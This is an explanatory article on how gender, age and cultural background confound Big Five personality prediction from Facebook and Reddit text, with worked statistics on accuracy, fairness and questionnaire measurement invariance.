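# Demographic confounding in personality prediction from social media text, and how demographic labels help to control it

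## Predicting Big Five traits from online text

Personality prediction from text estimates how a person would score on a personality questionnaire from their writing, such as Facebook posts or Reddit comments. It is a form of author profiling, which infers characteristics of a writer, such as gender, age or personality, from text. Researchers train a model on people who have supplied both their writing and their questionnaire answers, then apply it to people who have supplied only writing. However, writing also carries signs of the author's gender, age and cultural background, which also correlate with questionnaire scores. A variable that influences both the text and the trait score is a confounder. When a confounder is present, part of a model's apparent accuracy in predicting personality may come from detecting demographics.

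The traits are usually the Big Five: openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism. Psychologists identified them by collecting the words people use to describe one another and looking for those that cluster together. *Twenty Years of Personality Computing* (2025), a survey of the field, describes openness as being intellectual and insightful, conscientiousness as self-discipline and organization, extraversion as sociability and assertiveness, and agreeableness as friendliness and cooperation. Neuroticism runs from calm and confident to anxious and insecure. Each trait is a continuous scale, and most people fall near the middle.

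A questionnaire score is an average of a person's answers. *BIG5-TPoT* (Le, Chandra and colleagues, 2025) describes the procedure for the BFI-2, a common form with 60 statements. People rate each statement from 1 (disagree strongly) to 5 (agree strongly). Some statements describe the opposite of the trait, and for those the scorer subtracts the answer from 6. For example, compassion, one of three components of agreeableness, has four statements. Suppose someone gives a 5 to "I am compassionate and have a soft heart", a 4 to being helpful and unselfish, a 2 to feeling little sympathy and a 1 to being cold. The last two answers become 4 and 5, and the compassion score is 4.5. The agreeableness score is the average of compassion, respectfulness and trust. This is the self-report score, and a model's estimate from the same person's text is the predicted score. Self-report scores are imperfect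 because people may answer to make themselves look good and short questionnaires are noisy.

### What people use predicted traits for

Predicting traits from text is appealing because a trained model can score thousands of people in minutes without asking them any questions. *Twenty Years of Personality Computing* lists recruiting, marketing, healthcare and political persuasion among the applications, and it reports strong effects on voters.

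Researchers also use predicted personality scores, including scores from commercial products. *Don't you tweet me badly*, published in 2022, examined how anxiety spread between leaders and followers on Twitter during the COVID-19 pandemic. To control for personality, the study ran each Twitter profile through IBM Watson Personality Insights, a commercial service that needed only 100 words of tweets and compared its raw scores with a reference sample of one million people. If those scores partly reflected age and gender, the study controlled for a mix of personality and demographics rather than personality alone.

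In hiring, demographic confounding can harm individual applicants. Gjurković (2025), in *A Computational Framework for Interpretable Text-Based Personality Assessment from Social Media*, notes that younger people's slang and short sentences may lead a reader or a model to infer impulsiveness or low conscientiousness. Suppose an employer shortlists applicants by predicted conscientiousness, and the model scores younger applicants 0.3 standard deviations (an invented figure) lower than equally conscientious older ones. If scores are normally distributed, a cut-off that passes 20% of older applicants passes only about 13% of equally conscientious younger ones. Gjurković also notes that women may use more emotional vocabulary for social reasons, which can look like higher agreeableness or neuroticism. An advertiser who used such scores to target "anxious" users would reach many women who are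 not anxious and miss anxious men.

### A classic pipeline, step by step

*Automatic personality assessment through social media language* (Park, Schwartz and colleagues, 2015) used data from myPersonality, a Facebook application that about 4.5 million people installed between 2007 and 2012. Users took psychological tests and agreed to let researchers use their answers anonymously, and many also let the application read their status messages. The researchers kept users under 65 who had written at least 1,000 words and had given their gender and age. That left 71,556 users and over 15 million messages. The average user was 23 years old, and 63% were women. The researchers trained their models on 66,732 of these users and held out the other 4,824 for testing.

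The text first had to become numbers. The researchers split messages into words, emoticons and punctuation, and added two- and three-word phrases that occur far more often than chance would produce. Their measure for this was pointwise mutual information:

pmi(phrase) = log [ p(phrase) / product of p(word) over the words in the phrase ]

"Happy birthday" scores high because the two words appear together much more often than their separate frequencies imply. Keeping only words and phrases that at least 1% of users had written left 24,530. Each became two features, one for its relative frequency and one for whether the user had ever written it. A topic model, which groups words that tend to occur in the same messages, added 2,000 more features. One topic contained *human*, *spiritual*, *existence* and *universe*. In total, each person had 51,060 features.

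Most of these features are useless for predicting any given trait, and many overlap. So the researchers dropped every feature whose correlation with the trait did not pass a significance threshold. This left about 12,000 features for agreeableness and nearly 23,000 for conscientiousness. They then used principal components analysis, which replaces a large set of correlated features with a smaller set of weighted combinations, to reduce these to 5,106 predictors for each trait.

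The last step was ridge regression, one model per trait. Ordinary linear regression chooses the weights that make the squared errors on the training data as small as possible. Ridge regression minimizes

sum of (self-report score − predicted score)² + λ × sum of (weights²)

where λ sets how heavily large weights count against the solution. The penalty pulls the weights toward zero, so the model relies less on quirks of the training sample and does better on new people.

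On the 4,824 test users, predicted and self-report scores correlated at .43 for openness, .42 for extraversion, .37 for conscientiousness, and .35 for both agreeableness and neuroticism. The average correlation was .41 among users who had answered 100 questionnaire items and .34 among those who had answered 20. For 745 users, Park and colleagues also had ratings from a Facebook friend. These correlated with the users' self-reports at .32 on average, compared with .39 for the model's predictions. The difference was not statistically significant, and the friends had answered only two items per trait. In studies with better questionnaires, ratings from people who know someone well usually correlate with self-reports at .40 to .60.

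Two other findings bear on demographics. Predictions from one six-month period of messages correlated at about .70 with predictions from the next, which is close to the stability of questionnaires. A model that relied on gender or age would also make stable predictions, because neither changes much in six months. The predicted traits also correlated with each other more strongly than the questionnaire scores did. Agreeableness and conscientiousness correlated at .17 in the questionnaires and at .44 in the predictions. Park and colleagues suggest that the two traits share vocabulary, with words like "great" linked to high scores and swearing to low ones. Age or gender differences in vocabulary could produce the same overlap. The feature selection doesn't distinguish between these explanations, because it keeps any word that correlates with the trait, whatever the reason.

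### What a correlation of .4 means for one person

The correlation coefficient, r, is the usual measure of accuracy in this field. It is the covariance of predicted and self-report scores divided by the product of their standard deviations. It runs from −1 to 1, where 0 means no linear relation and 1 means the points fall exactly on a rising line. Its square is the proportion of variance the two sets of scores share, so at r = .4 they share 16% of their variance.

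A correlation of 0.4 is small for predicting a single person's score. If scores are normally distributed, someone whose predicted extraversion is one standard deviation above average, higher than about 84% of people, has an expected self-report score only 0.4 standard deviations above average. The spread around that estimate is √(1 − 0.16), or 0.92 standard deviations, barely narrower than the spread across all people. On a five-point scale with an average of 3.5 and a standard deviation of 0.75, the estimate is 3.8 and the 95% range runs from roughly 2.5 to the top of the scale. About a third of people with this predicted score would describe themselves as less extraverted than average. When two people are chosen at random, the one with the higher predicted score has the higher self-report score about 63% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

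The same accuracy can be quite useful for large groups, since random errors cancel when a researcher averages over thousands of people. But a skew that affects everyone of one gender or age stays in the group average, and a bigger sample makes that average more precise without removing the skew.

### How the models have changed, and how well they do now

Few researchers would now start by counting words. Three newer approaches use pretrained language models. The first uses the model to turn a text into an embedding, a vector of several hundred or more numbers that encodes the text's meaning in context, and then trains a small model to predict the trait from that vector. The second, fine-tuning, continues the training of a pretrained transformer, the type of neural network behind current language models, on texts by people whose trait scores are known. The third, prompting, involves no further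 training and simply asks a chatbot-style model to infer the scores from someone's posts. *A Survey of Large Language Models for Perception and Measurement* (2026) finds all three in current work on social media. Peters and Matz (2023), in *Large Language Models Can Infer Psychological Dispositions of Social Media Users*, ran an early test of prompting on Facebook posts.

The most informative result on prompting with social media text comes from Marengo, Montag and Settanni (2025), *Inferring Personality From Social Media Activity Using Large Language Models*. They gave GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro two years of posts by 1,214 Italian Facebook users, asked each model ten times for ratings on all five traits, and averaged the answers. The users had filled in a ten-item questionnaire with two items per trait. The table compares the averaged ratings with the 2015 regression.

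| Trait | Trained regression, 2015 | Prompted models, 2025 | Prompted models, corrected for questionnaire error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Openness | .43 | .20 | .31 |
| Conscientiousness | .37 | .17 | .23 |
| Extraversion | .42 | .23 | .27 |
| Agreeableness | .35 | .14 | .24 |
| Neuroticism | .35 | .13 | .18 |

The correction divides each correlation by the square root of the questionnaire's reliability. For agreeableness the reliability was only .32, so the correction raises the correlation from .14 to .24. Corrected figures estimate what the models would achieve against an error-free questionnaire, so the uncorrected column is the fairer comparison with the 2015 results.

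Even that match is loose, because the two studies differ in language, questionnaire and period, and the 2015 model learned from tens of thousands of scored users while the prompted models had none to learn from. Marengo and colleagues also controlled for sex and age, so their correlations exclude whatever the models gained from those two attributes. The 2015 correlations pool all test users regardless of sex or age. Some of the drop from the first column to the second may therefore be demographic signal that the later study removed, but the two sets of figures are not enough to determine how much.

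GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro are now old models, and newer ones may do better. Other recent results on social media text are no better, though they also come from older or smaller models. *Mind Reading or Misreading?* (Di Cursi, Boldrini and colleagues, 2025) tested five models on three datasets and found no prompting set-up that reliably distinguished high scorers from low scorers. A follow-up by the same group, *Large Language Models as Digital Twins* (Di Cursi, Boldrini and colleagues, 2026), had GPT-4 and three small open models fill in the BFI-2 as each of 125 Facebook users. Giving the models a user's posts did not consistently improve their answers. GPT-4 tended to rate users as open, and most of them were. Its average error on openness was only 0.50 points, but it was about 1.1 points for the least open quarter of users and 0.2 for the most open quarter.

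Trained models also have problems. Maharjan, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Psychometric Evaluation of Large Language Model Embeddings for Personality Trait Prediction*, report that a network trained on text representations beat prompting by 45% on Reddit posts. But they treated about 935,000 posts by 1,568 people as independent samples, so posts by the same author could appear in both the training and the test data, and the network could have benefited from recognizing authors. Le and colleagues predicted traits from 5,810 student essays and compared their models with always guessing the average. For extraversion, guessing the average was off by 0.587 points, a standard representation-based model by 0.578, and their improved version by 0.564.

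Personality seems easier to predict from writing or speech that people produce for a study. In *Assessing personality using zero-shot generative AI scoring of brief open-ended text*, Wright, Ringwald and colleagues (2026) had seven commercial models score streams of thought and daily video diaries. The models' scores agreed with self-reports at least as closely as ratings by people who know the person do. A model trained on life narratives, *FACET* (2026), reached .60 for openness but only .15 for neuroticism. Neither result can be assumed to hold for tweets and Reddit comments without a test.

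Demographics are easier to predict from text than Big Five traits. On PANDORA, a collection of Reddit comments with personality and demographic labels, Gjurković predicted the traits at correlations of .2 to .4, but gender with over 90% accuracy and age at correlations of up to .7. *Digital Phenotyping of Big Five Personality Traits*, a meta-analysis of Facebook studies, put average accuracy for the traits at .34 and found it higher where the models included demographic variables. A model given only text can infer much of the same demographic information from the words. So when a predicted score correlates at .4 with a questionnaire, some of that correlation may reflect the author's demographics rather than the trait.

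## How gender and age get into a predicted trait score

Personality, gender and age all influence both how people answer a personality questionnaire and what they post online. People write about things that come with their stage of life, such as homework, a new job or children, and women and men differ on average in topics and style. During training, a model gives weight to any word that helps to predict the questionnaire scores.

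Women write the word "husband" more often than men do. If the women in the training data also score higher on neuroticism than the men, "husband" will predict neuroticism, even if women who mention husbands score no higher than women who never do. The model's predictions then depend on gender, although gender was not one of its inputs.

Part of the difference between women's and men's writing, however, comes from personality. If women are more anxious on average, and anxious people write more about their worries, then women will write more about worries because of the trait the model should measure. A word like "worried" can therefore mark gender and also be sound evidence of neuroticism. Gender differences in text confound the prediction only when they come from something else, as with "husband". Counting how often women and men use a word doesn't show whether the difference comes from personality.

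How much a predicted score reflects gender and age depends on how strongly they relate to the questionnaire scores and how clearly they show in text.

### Gender and age differences in questionnaire scores

In *Revisiting Gender Differences in Personality*, Beatrice Rammstedt and her team compared women and men among 143,313 adults in representative samples from 27 countries. Women scored higher on neuroticism (d = 0.40) and agreeableness (d = 0.35), where d is the difference between the two group averages divided by the standard deviation within the groups. Women's and men's neuroticism scores still overlap a lot. If scores are normally distributed, the average woman scores higher than about 66% of men, and a randomly chosen woman outscores a randomly chosen man about 61% of the time. The team found smaller differences in openness and conscientiousness and none in extraversion. The gaps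 were wider in more individualistic countries.

The OECD's *How are social and emotional skills distributed in the adult population?* covers age as well as gender. It uses data from the 2023 Survey of Adult Skills, which included people aged 16 to 65. The age column compares people aged 55 to 65 with those aged 25 to 34.

| Trait | Women compared with men | Older adults compared with younger |
|---|---|---|
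| Openness | Higher in twelve countries, lower in England, otherwise similar | Lower in most countries |
| Conscientiousness | Higher in nearly all countries | Higher in nearly all countries |
| Extraversion | Mixed | Lower in most countries |
| Agreeableness | Higher in all countries | Higher in most countries |
| Neuroticism | Higher in all countries | Lower in twelve countries, higher in six |

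Men and women can have similar average extraversion scores but differ on the trait's components. Women reported more sociability, while men reported slightly more assertiveness and energy. A model that relies mostly on sociable vocabulary could therefore rate women as more extraverted even where the questionnaire totals barely differ. The age difference in openness also has a lot to do with schooling. It disappeared or reversed in many countries when the OECD analysis adjusted for education and other background characteristics.

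The gender gap in neuroticism also varies with age. In most countries it was widest among people aged 16 to 24 and narrowest among those aged 45 to 65. Users of myPersonality, the Facebook project described above, were 23 on average, so a model trained on their data learns the gender gap near its widest and may then apply it to people in their fifties.

*Comparing age differences in cognition, personality, and political orientation* (Cohen, Lempert and colleagues, 2026) reports how traits differed with age among 1,758 American adults. With education held constant, neuroticism fell by 0.0185 points per year of age on a five-point scale, while agreeableness rose by 0.0104 and conscientiousness by 0.0112. Across a 40-year age gap, neuroticism would be 0.74 points lower, agreeableness about 0.42 higher and conscientiousness about 0.45 higher.

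Both surveys questioned people of different ages at one point in time, so they can't separate the effects of growing older from differences between generations. This doesn't affect a model's accuracy at the time of training, because the model can use either, but it matters when someone reuses the model ten years later. If the generations differ, 30-year-olds may by then be more or less conscientious on average than they were when the model was trained.

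### How clearly gender and age show in text

Schwartz, Eichstaedt and colleagues (2013), in *Personality, Gender, and Age in the Language of Social Media*, predicted gender, age and personality traits from the same people's writing. They used status updates from 74,859 myPersonality users, 62% of them women, with an average of 4,129 words per user. The features were words, short phrases and topics, much like those in Park and colleagues' 2015 regression. They trained the models on 75% of the users and tested them on the rest. They predicted gender with a support vector machine, which finds the boundary that best separates two groups, and predicted age and the traits with ridge regression.

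*PANDORA Talks* (Gjurković, Karan and colleagues, 2020) reports comparable baselines for Reddit comments. The researchers had gender for 3,084 users, age for 2,324 and Big Five scores for 1,608. They measured gender predictions with the F1 score, which combines the share of a group's members that a model finds with the share of its assignments to that group that are correct. A perfect model scores 1.

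| Predicted from text | Facebook, Schwartz and colleagues | Reddit, Gjurković and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Gender | 91.9% correct | F1 of .904 |
| Age | .84 | .750 |
| Openness | .42 | .265 |
| Conscientiousness | .35 | .273 |
| Extraversion | .38 | .387 |
| Agreeableness | .31 | .270 |
| Neuroticism | .31 | .283 |

In the Facebook data, predicted and actual age shared 71% of their variance (the squared correlation), while predicted and self-reported traits shared between 10% and 18%. This is partly because people rarely get their own age wrong, whereas questionnaire scores contain a lot of noise that no model can predict. The Reddit figure for each trait comes from the best of several models. For every trait except openness, that model also used predicted Myers-Briggs types, for which Reddit had far more labelled users.

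These systems are old, and a current one would probably identify gender and age at least as well. The results for prompted models described earlier show less evidence of progress in predicting traits.

The differences in vocabulary that Schwartz and colleagues found help explain why age and gender can be predicted so accurately from text. Distinctive words included "school", "homework" and "ugh" for users aged 13 to 18, "semester" and "register" for those aged 19 to 22, and "at work" and "new job" for those aged 23 to 29. Use of "I" fell steadily with age, while "we" became more common after 22. Women used "excited", "love you" and heart emoticons more often, and men used swear words and "xbox" more often.

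Some language features correlate with both demographics and personality traits. Articles ("the", "a", "an") were more common among men, older users and people high in openness. Anger words were more common among men, younger users, people low in agreeableness or conscientiousness, and people high in neuroticism. So a model that uses articles to estimate openness will tend to rate men and older people as more open, unless its other weights cancel this out. But in the 2023 survey, men were more open than women only in England, and older adults were mostly less open than younger ones.

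Schwartz and colleagues held gender and age constant when they calculated these trait associations, so articles and anger words do carry some information about personality itself. Their prediction models, however, received only language, with no control for gender or age, so they could use any demographic information the language contained.

### Confounding and three problems that resemble it

Confounding by gender can make an association look too strong or too weak, and it probably does both with anger words. Men use more anger words than women and score lower on agreeableness, so the raw correlation between anger words and low agreeableness partly reflects the difference between men and women and is too strong. Anger words also go with high neuroticism when gender and age are held constant, but men score lower on neuroticism, which weakens the raw correlation. Controlling for gender would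 therefore make anger words look less useful for predicting agreeableness and more useful for predicting neuroticism.

Effect modification means that a word or feature relates to the trait differently in different groups. *Inferring Human Traits From Facebook Statuses* (Cutler and Kulis, 2018) describes an example involving militarism (an interest in military matters, not a Big Five trait). Earlier researchers had counted by hand how many sensational interests, such as weapons or the occult, people mentioned in their statuses. Higher counts went with more militarism among men and less among women. If two such slopes are equally steep and the groups are equally large, the relation may disappear in a model trained on everyone. The model needs a separate weight for each gender, because adding gender only as a control variable shifts the average prediction for women and men but leaves them with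 one shared slope.

Measurement bias is a fault in the questionnaire score. One source is yes-saying, the habit of agreeing with statements whatever their content. *The Developmental Psychometrics of Big Five Self-Reports* (Soto, John and colleagues, 2008) studied people aged 10 to 20 and found that yes-saying varied widely among the younger participants, which strongly affected the questionnaire's statistical properties. Whether yes-saying changes a person's score depends on the scale's balance of ordinary and reversed statements. If the habit adds one point to every answer on the four-statement compassion scale described earlier, two answers rise by a point, the two reversed answers fall by a point, and the score stays the same. On a scale with three ordinary statements and one reversed, the score rises by half a point. If younger people are more prone to yes-saying on average, a model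 trained on scores from this second scale will learn to associate teenage vocabulary with a higher level of the trait.

A questionnaire may also measure different things at different ages. Jackson, Condon and Beck (2021), in *Age Differences in Personality Structure*, analyzed 369,151 people aged 14 to 90 and found that the traits became less distinct through adulthood. Answers to the questionnaire statements followed the Big Five pattern among younger adults but not among older ones. An older person's conscientiousness score may therefore reflect several traits at once, and adjusting for age can't separate them.

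PANDORA has another form of measurement bias because its scores come from several online tests, which users reported in their comments. Some tests compare each person with everyone who took the test, and others only with people of the same gender and age. With the second kind, a woman and a man who give identical answers can receive different percentiles. Comparing people within their own gender removes the gender gap from some users' scores but not the gender differences in their writing, so the dataset may understate how much detecting gender would help a model predict trait scores elsewhere.

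The last of the four problems is sample selection, or who ends up in the data. Cohen and colleagues gave the same questionnaire to American adults on six paid recruitment platforms in the spring and summer of 2021. On the three platforms where people choose studies from a list, older participants were more extraverted and slightly more open than younger ones. On the other three, which invite people from existing panels, extraversion was unrelated to age and older participants were less open. A model trained on posts by the first group could use references to grandchildren as a sign of extraversion, which would be a mistake in the second group.

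Selection is also strong in Reddit data. PANDORA has Big Five scores only for users who took a personality test and posted the result. Their average percentile was 37 for extraversion and about 63 for openness. Gjurković and colleagues caution that their sample may not represent Reddit users and certainly doesn't represent the general population.

### How much accuracy gender alone can supply

A short calculation shows how far a model could get by detecting gender and nothing else. The figures are illustrative. Suppose a sample is half women and half men, and the women score 0.4 standard deviations higher on a trait, about the size of the neuroticism gap. Code women as +1 and men as −1, and set the standard deviation within each group to 1. The covariance between gender and the trait is then d/2, and the variance of the trait is 1 (within the groups) plus d²/4 (between them). The correlation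 between gender and the trait is

r = (d/2) / √(1 + d²/4) = d / √(d² + 4) = 0.4 / √4.16 = .196

A detector that identifies gender correctly 91.9% of the time, with errors equally common for women and men, correlates with actual gender at .919 − .081 = .838. Gender correlates with neuroticism at .196, so if the detector's errors are unrelated to neuroticism, its output correlates with the trait at .838 × .196, or about .16. Schwartz and colleagues reached .31 for neuroticism with their full model. Gender detection alone could therefore produce a correlation about half as large and explain a little over a quarter as much of the variance in self-report scores.

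The assumption about errors is probably too simple. Gjurković and colleagues trained a gender classifier on other Reddit users and examined its mistakes on PANDORA. Of the women it misclassified as men, 64% were "thinking" types on the Myers-Briggs test, compared with 47% of the women it classified correctly. Of the men it misclassified as women, only 29% were thinking types, compared with 61% of the other men. Thinking types tend to score low on agreeableness, with a correlation of −.55. A gender detector's output therefore partly reflects agreeableness, and would correlate with that trait more strongly than the multiplication implies.

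Age can contribute in the same way. The standard deviation of age in the Facebook sample was about 9 years, so with the yearly slope of −0.0185 from Cohen and colleagues, neuroticism would fall by 0.17 points per standard deviation of age. If the questionnaire scores have a standard deviation of 0.75 points, age and neuroticism correlate at about −.22, and an age detector whose estimates correlate at .84 with actual age would by itself predict neuroticism with a correlation of about .19. That is probably too high, because the slope was steeper in Cohen and colleagues' paid samples than among the 2.7 million unpaid volunteers they used for comparison.

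To find out how much accuracy remains when gender is constant, researchers use a partial correlation. It takes out of both the predicted score and the self-report score whatever gender explains, then correlates what is left:

partial r = (r_ps − r_pg × r_sg) / √[(1 − r_pg²)(1 − r_sg²)]

Here p is the predicted score, s the self-report score and g gender. Suppose a predicted score correlates at .31 with the self-report score and at .50 with gender, and the self-report score correlates with gender at .196. Then

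partial r = (.31 − .50 × .196) / √(.75 × .962) = .212 / .849 = .25

So the correlation falls from .31 to .25. Most of the accuracy survives, though some of the remainder may still come from age.

An accurate model would produce predicted scores that correlate with gender at about .50, even though the trait itself correlates with gender at only .196. When a least-squares model's predictions correlate with self-report scores at .31, they spread only about 0.31 times as widely as those scores. They stay near the average because the text contains little information about each person's trait. But gender can be inferred from the text, so the predictions keep most of the gender gap. If they keep 0.30 of the original 0.40, then half of that remaining gap, 0.15, divided by the spread of 0.31 gives a correlation with gender of .48.

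Gender differences are therefore much larger, relative to the spread of scores, in predicted scores than in self-report scores. This matters if, for example, an advertiser wants to reach the most neurotic 10% of users. With the figures above and normal distributions, women make up about 67% of that group if it is chosen by self-report score and about 89% if it is chosen by predicted score. This difference could occur even if the model's average prediction for each gender were correct.

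### Gender differences read off predicted scores

Some researchers use predicted scores to study how women and men differ, and this is close to circular. Gu, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Modeling of User Portrait Through Social Media*, collected Big Five scores from 100 volunteers on Sina Weibo, a Chinese microblogging service. They used the volunteers' posts to work out how word categories map onto traits, applied this mapping to 6,467 users, and compared the predicted scores of women and men. If such a mapping is linear, the gap between the genders is

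gap = sum over word categories of weight × (women's average use − men's average use)

Everything in the brackets is a difference in language. Apart from the volunteers, nobody in the comparison needed to have answered a questionnaire.

Gu and colleagues concluded that men were more conscientious (50.1 against 48.7) and slightly more agreeable, and that women were more extraverted (46.5 against 44.4) and more neurotic (51.6 against 49.7). The neuroticism result fits the questionnaire studies, but in the 2023 survey women reported more conscientiousness than men in nearly all countries and more agreeableness in all of them. Weibo users may really differ from the people surveyed. Women and men may also use the same word categories for different reasons, or the weights may be inaccurate, since a correlation estimated from 100 people has a standard error of about .1. The predicted scores alone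 are not enough to tell which explanation is right. They are also not enough to explain the reported rise in conscientiousness and agreeableness with age, even though it matches what older people say about themselves.

### Whether demographic information in a score is an error

Gender and age are legitimate information if the only aim is to predict self-report scores with the smallest average error. Women score slightly higher on neuroticism on average, so a model that ignores gender will predict it slightly less well. Schwartz and colleagues distinguished prediction, which seeks the best combination of words and weights, from understanding personality, which requires knowing which words go with a trait when gender and age are held constant. It was therefore reasonable for them to control for gender and age only in the word lists. Problems arise when someone uses a score built for prediction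 to draw conclusions about personality.

Suppose an illness is more common in women, correlating with gender at .30, but is unrelated to neuroticism among women or among men. Self-reported neuroticism correlates with gender at .196, so it will correlate with the illness at .196 × .30, or .06. A predicted score that correlates with gender at .50, and is otherwise unrelated to the illness, will correlate with it at .15. A researcher using the predicted score would report a personality risk factor more than twice as strong as a questionnaire would suggest, although both correlations are entirely due to gender.

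Even when prediction is the only goal, a model that mostly infers demographics may be of little use to someone who already has them. Cutler and Kulis make this point about Cambridge Analytica, the political consultancy that gathered Facebook profiles to model voters. Cutler and Kulis built a militarism predictor of the kind the firm might have used. It was fairly accurate, but its two most heavily weighted words were "xbox" and "man", and Facebook's advertising platform already let clients select people by gender and by interest in gaming. For such a client, the text is useful only to the extent that it adds to what the platform already offers.

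The objection is strongest where a score affects an individual. Cutler and Kulis also trained a classifier to tell atheists from agnostics, a different task from Big Five prediction, and checked its errors by gender. In the test data, 45% of the men and 68% of the women were agnostic. The classifier labelled 41% of the men and 76% of the women agnostic, which widened the gap from about 24 percentage points to 35. It mislabelled 68% of the female atheists and 33% of the male ones, compared with 20% of the female agnostics and 48% of the male ones. Most of the errors involved people in the less common group for their gender. The test set had only 312 people, 50 of them female atheists, so the exact percentages are uncertain, but the pattern is unlikely to be due to chance.

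Cutler and Kulis suggest that a model amplifies a characteristic that correlates with the target and is easy to extract from text. Gender is much easier to extract than belief in God. It is also easier to extract than any Big Five trait, so personality models are likely to amplify it too, most of all for neuroticism and agreeableness, where the gender gaps are largest.

Cutler and Kulis judge fairness by whether error rates differ between groups, a standard called disparate mistreatment. For a continuous trait, a similar standard would require women and men with the same level of the trait to receive the same predicted score on average. The neuroticism example above falls well short of this standard. A woman and a man who both have exactly average self-report scores would receive predicted scores about 0.27 standard deviations apart, almost as far apart as women and men in general (0.30).

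If the gender gap in questionnaire scores reflects a real difference in neuroticism, a model that reproduces it is right on average for women and for men, and closing the gap would underestimate women's neuroticism and overestimate men's. This defence is weaker to the extent that the gap comes from how women and men answer questionnaires. A job applicant also has reason to object to an estimate that mostly reflects other people of the same gender. When the group averages differ, a model can be right on average for each gender without relying on those averages only if it measures the trait almost perfectly. At correlations of .3 or .4, it has to fail at least one of these two standards.

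## Cultural background and the comparability of questionnaire scores

Cultural background can confound trait prediction as gender and age can, but it is harder to control because it covers country, first language, dialect and ethnicity, which do not always coincide. For example, a nurse who grew up in Manila speaking Tagalog might now post in English from Toronto. Her country label would be Canada, but her first language is Tagalog, her English may keep features of Philippine English, and she belongs to an ethnic minority where she lives.

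People's country affects how they spell and what they write about, such as elections and public holidays. Their first language affects their grammar in a second. A model trained mostly on one dialect can process standard words from another as slang or mistakes. Groups also differ in how much they think it proper to disclose in public about their feelings or family. Any of these differences can be confounded with personality, as the use of "husband" was in the gender example. If the British users in a training set score lower on extraversion than the American ones, "colour" will predict introversion, even though spelling is unrelated to sociability.

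Researchers rarely have the labels to check for this. PANDORA has country labels for only some of its users. In research on mental illness, *Key language markers of depression on social media depend on race* (Rai, Stade and colleagues, 2024) cites a review of social media studies, none of which accounted for any demographic variable beyond age and gender. When a cultural label exists, it is usually country. *Understanding and assessing personality across cultures* (Sheppard, Bizumic and colleagues, 2026) reviews 233 publications and describes the field as largely cross-national. It points out that national customs mostly come from the ethnic majority, so a country label fits members of minorities less well.

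Country also tends to vary with other variables. *Bridging Cultures in the Era of Big Data*, a framework for comparing social media text across languages, gives the example of Twitter and Sina Weibo. About 72% of Twitter's American users are men, while 64% of Weibo's users are women. Weibo also censors more heavily, so its users may care about topics they don't post about. A minimum text length is also hard to set fairly, because English needs nearly four times as many characters as Chinese to express the same content. A researcher who pools the two platforms can't separate country from language, platform or gender without further labels.

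### How culture can distort a self-report score

Culture can also distort the questionnaire scores that a model learns from, for example through response style, which is how people use a rating scale regardless of what the statement says. *Personality Assessment across Cultures*, an open textbook chapter, reports that Black respondents choose the ends of a scale more often than White respondents, who choose them more often than Asian respondents.

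Reversed statements cancel out yes-saying, as the compassion example showed, but they don't cancel out the habit of choosing the ends of the scale. Suppose two people are equally compassionate. One answers cautiously, giving the two ordinary statements a 4 and the two reversed ones a 2, and scores 4. The other gives 5s and 1s and scores 5. The habit raises scores above the middle of the scale and lowers scores below it, so it raises a group's average on a trait that most people claim to have.

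People also judge themselves against those around them. Someone who arrives five minutes late may feel disorganized in a country where most people are punctual, but organized in a country where few people are. If everyone compares themselves with their compatriots, a real difference between two countries can disappear from the average scores, even though the scores still rank people correctly within each country.

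Translation can also change an item's meaning. Sheppard and colleagues give the example of "talkative", a standard sign of extraversion that can take on an extra, negative meaning in Portuguese, Samoan or German. Even a well-translated item may measure something different in another culture. In China, *renqing* is a set of social norms that includes generosity towards others, so a statement about being helpful and unselfish may partly measure how closely a Chinese respondent follows those norms, rather than how agreeable the person is.

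### Measurement invariance

A questionnaire has measurement invariance across groups if people with the same level of a trait have the same expected answers whichever group they belong to. Psychologists test this with a factor model, which treats each answer as

answer = intercept + loading × trait level + error

The loading is how steeply answers to a statement rise with the trait. The intercept is the answer expected from someone whose trait level is zero on the model's scale, which is usually the average of a reference group. Researchers fit the model to all the groups at once, then require more and more of its parameters to be equal across groups.

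| Level of invariance | What must be equal across groups | What it allows |
|---|---|---|
| Configural | Which statements belong to which trait | Saying that the questionnaire has the same structure |
| Metric | Also the loadings | Comparing how the trait relates to other variables |
| Scalar | Also the intercepts | Comparing group averages |
| Residual | Also the error variances | Treating scores as equally precise |

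If a constraint makes the model fit the data noticeably worse, that level fails. Researchers often measure fit with the comparative fit index (CFI), on which 1 is a perfect fit, and they commonly accept a drop of up to .01 at each step.

Suppose one of four agreeableness statements has an intercept 0.6 points higher in one country because of a norm like *renqing*. People there will score 0.15 points higher on the four-statement average than equally agreeable people elsewhere. With a standard deviation of 0.75 points, that is a fifth of a standard deviation. If the loadings are identical in the two countries, the questionnaire would pass the metric test but fail the scalar one. For personality prediction, scalar invariance matters most when researchers pool people from several countries, because the model then learns from differences between country averages as well as differences between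 individuals within each country.

### What the tests find

Sheppard and colleagues found no questionnaire with full scalar invariance across cultures, and they caution against comparing average personality between cultures.

| Questionnaire | Strictest level supported | Where |
|---|---|---|
| NEO-PI-R (long form) | Scalar, but only configural for openness | 23 cultures |
| IPIP-NEO-120 (free, 120 statements) | Scalar for neuroticism, extraversion and conscientiousness; metric for agreeableness and openness | 12 countries, English version only |
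| BFI-44 | Metric, except for neuroticism | 31 countries |
| BFI-2 (60 statements) | Partial scalar (some intercepts differ) | United States and Serbia |
| BFI-2, 15-statement selection | Scalar | France, Germany, Poland, Spain and the United States |
| BFI-10 | None | Across countries |

The 15-statement selection passed because its developers used an automated search to find a good short set of statements. It covers only five Western countries, and its reliability is low, averaging .63. The review found no study of invariance across cultures for the 50-statement IPIP form. A study in India found a Kannada translation of the BFI-2 unsuitable for use.

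Openness is the hardest trait to compare across cultures. In several Asian and African samples, people's answers to the openness statements correlate weakly with one another, and researchers have not always been able to recover openness as a separate trait outside the West. An openness model trained on data from many countries may therefore learn somewhat different things from each.

*Personality traits across countries* takes a more favourable view of the Big Five, arguing that the traits are similar across cultures. It notes that women reported more neuroticism and agreeableness than men across 56 cultures, but it also describes a study of illiterate farmers in the Amazon that found only two traits, resembling agreeableness and conscientiousness. Even if nearly every country shows the same five traits and higher neuroticism and agreeableness scores among women, a given score can still mean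 a higher level of the trait in one country than in another.

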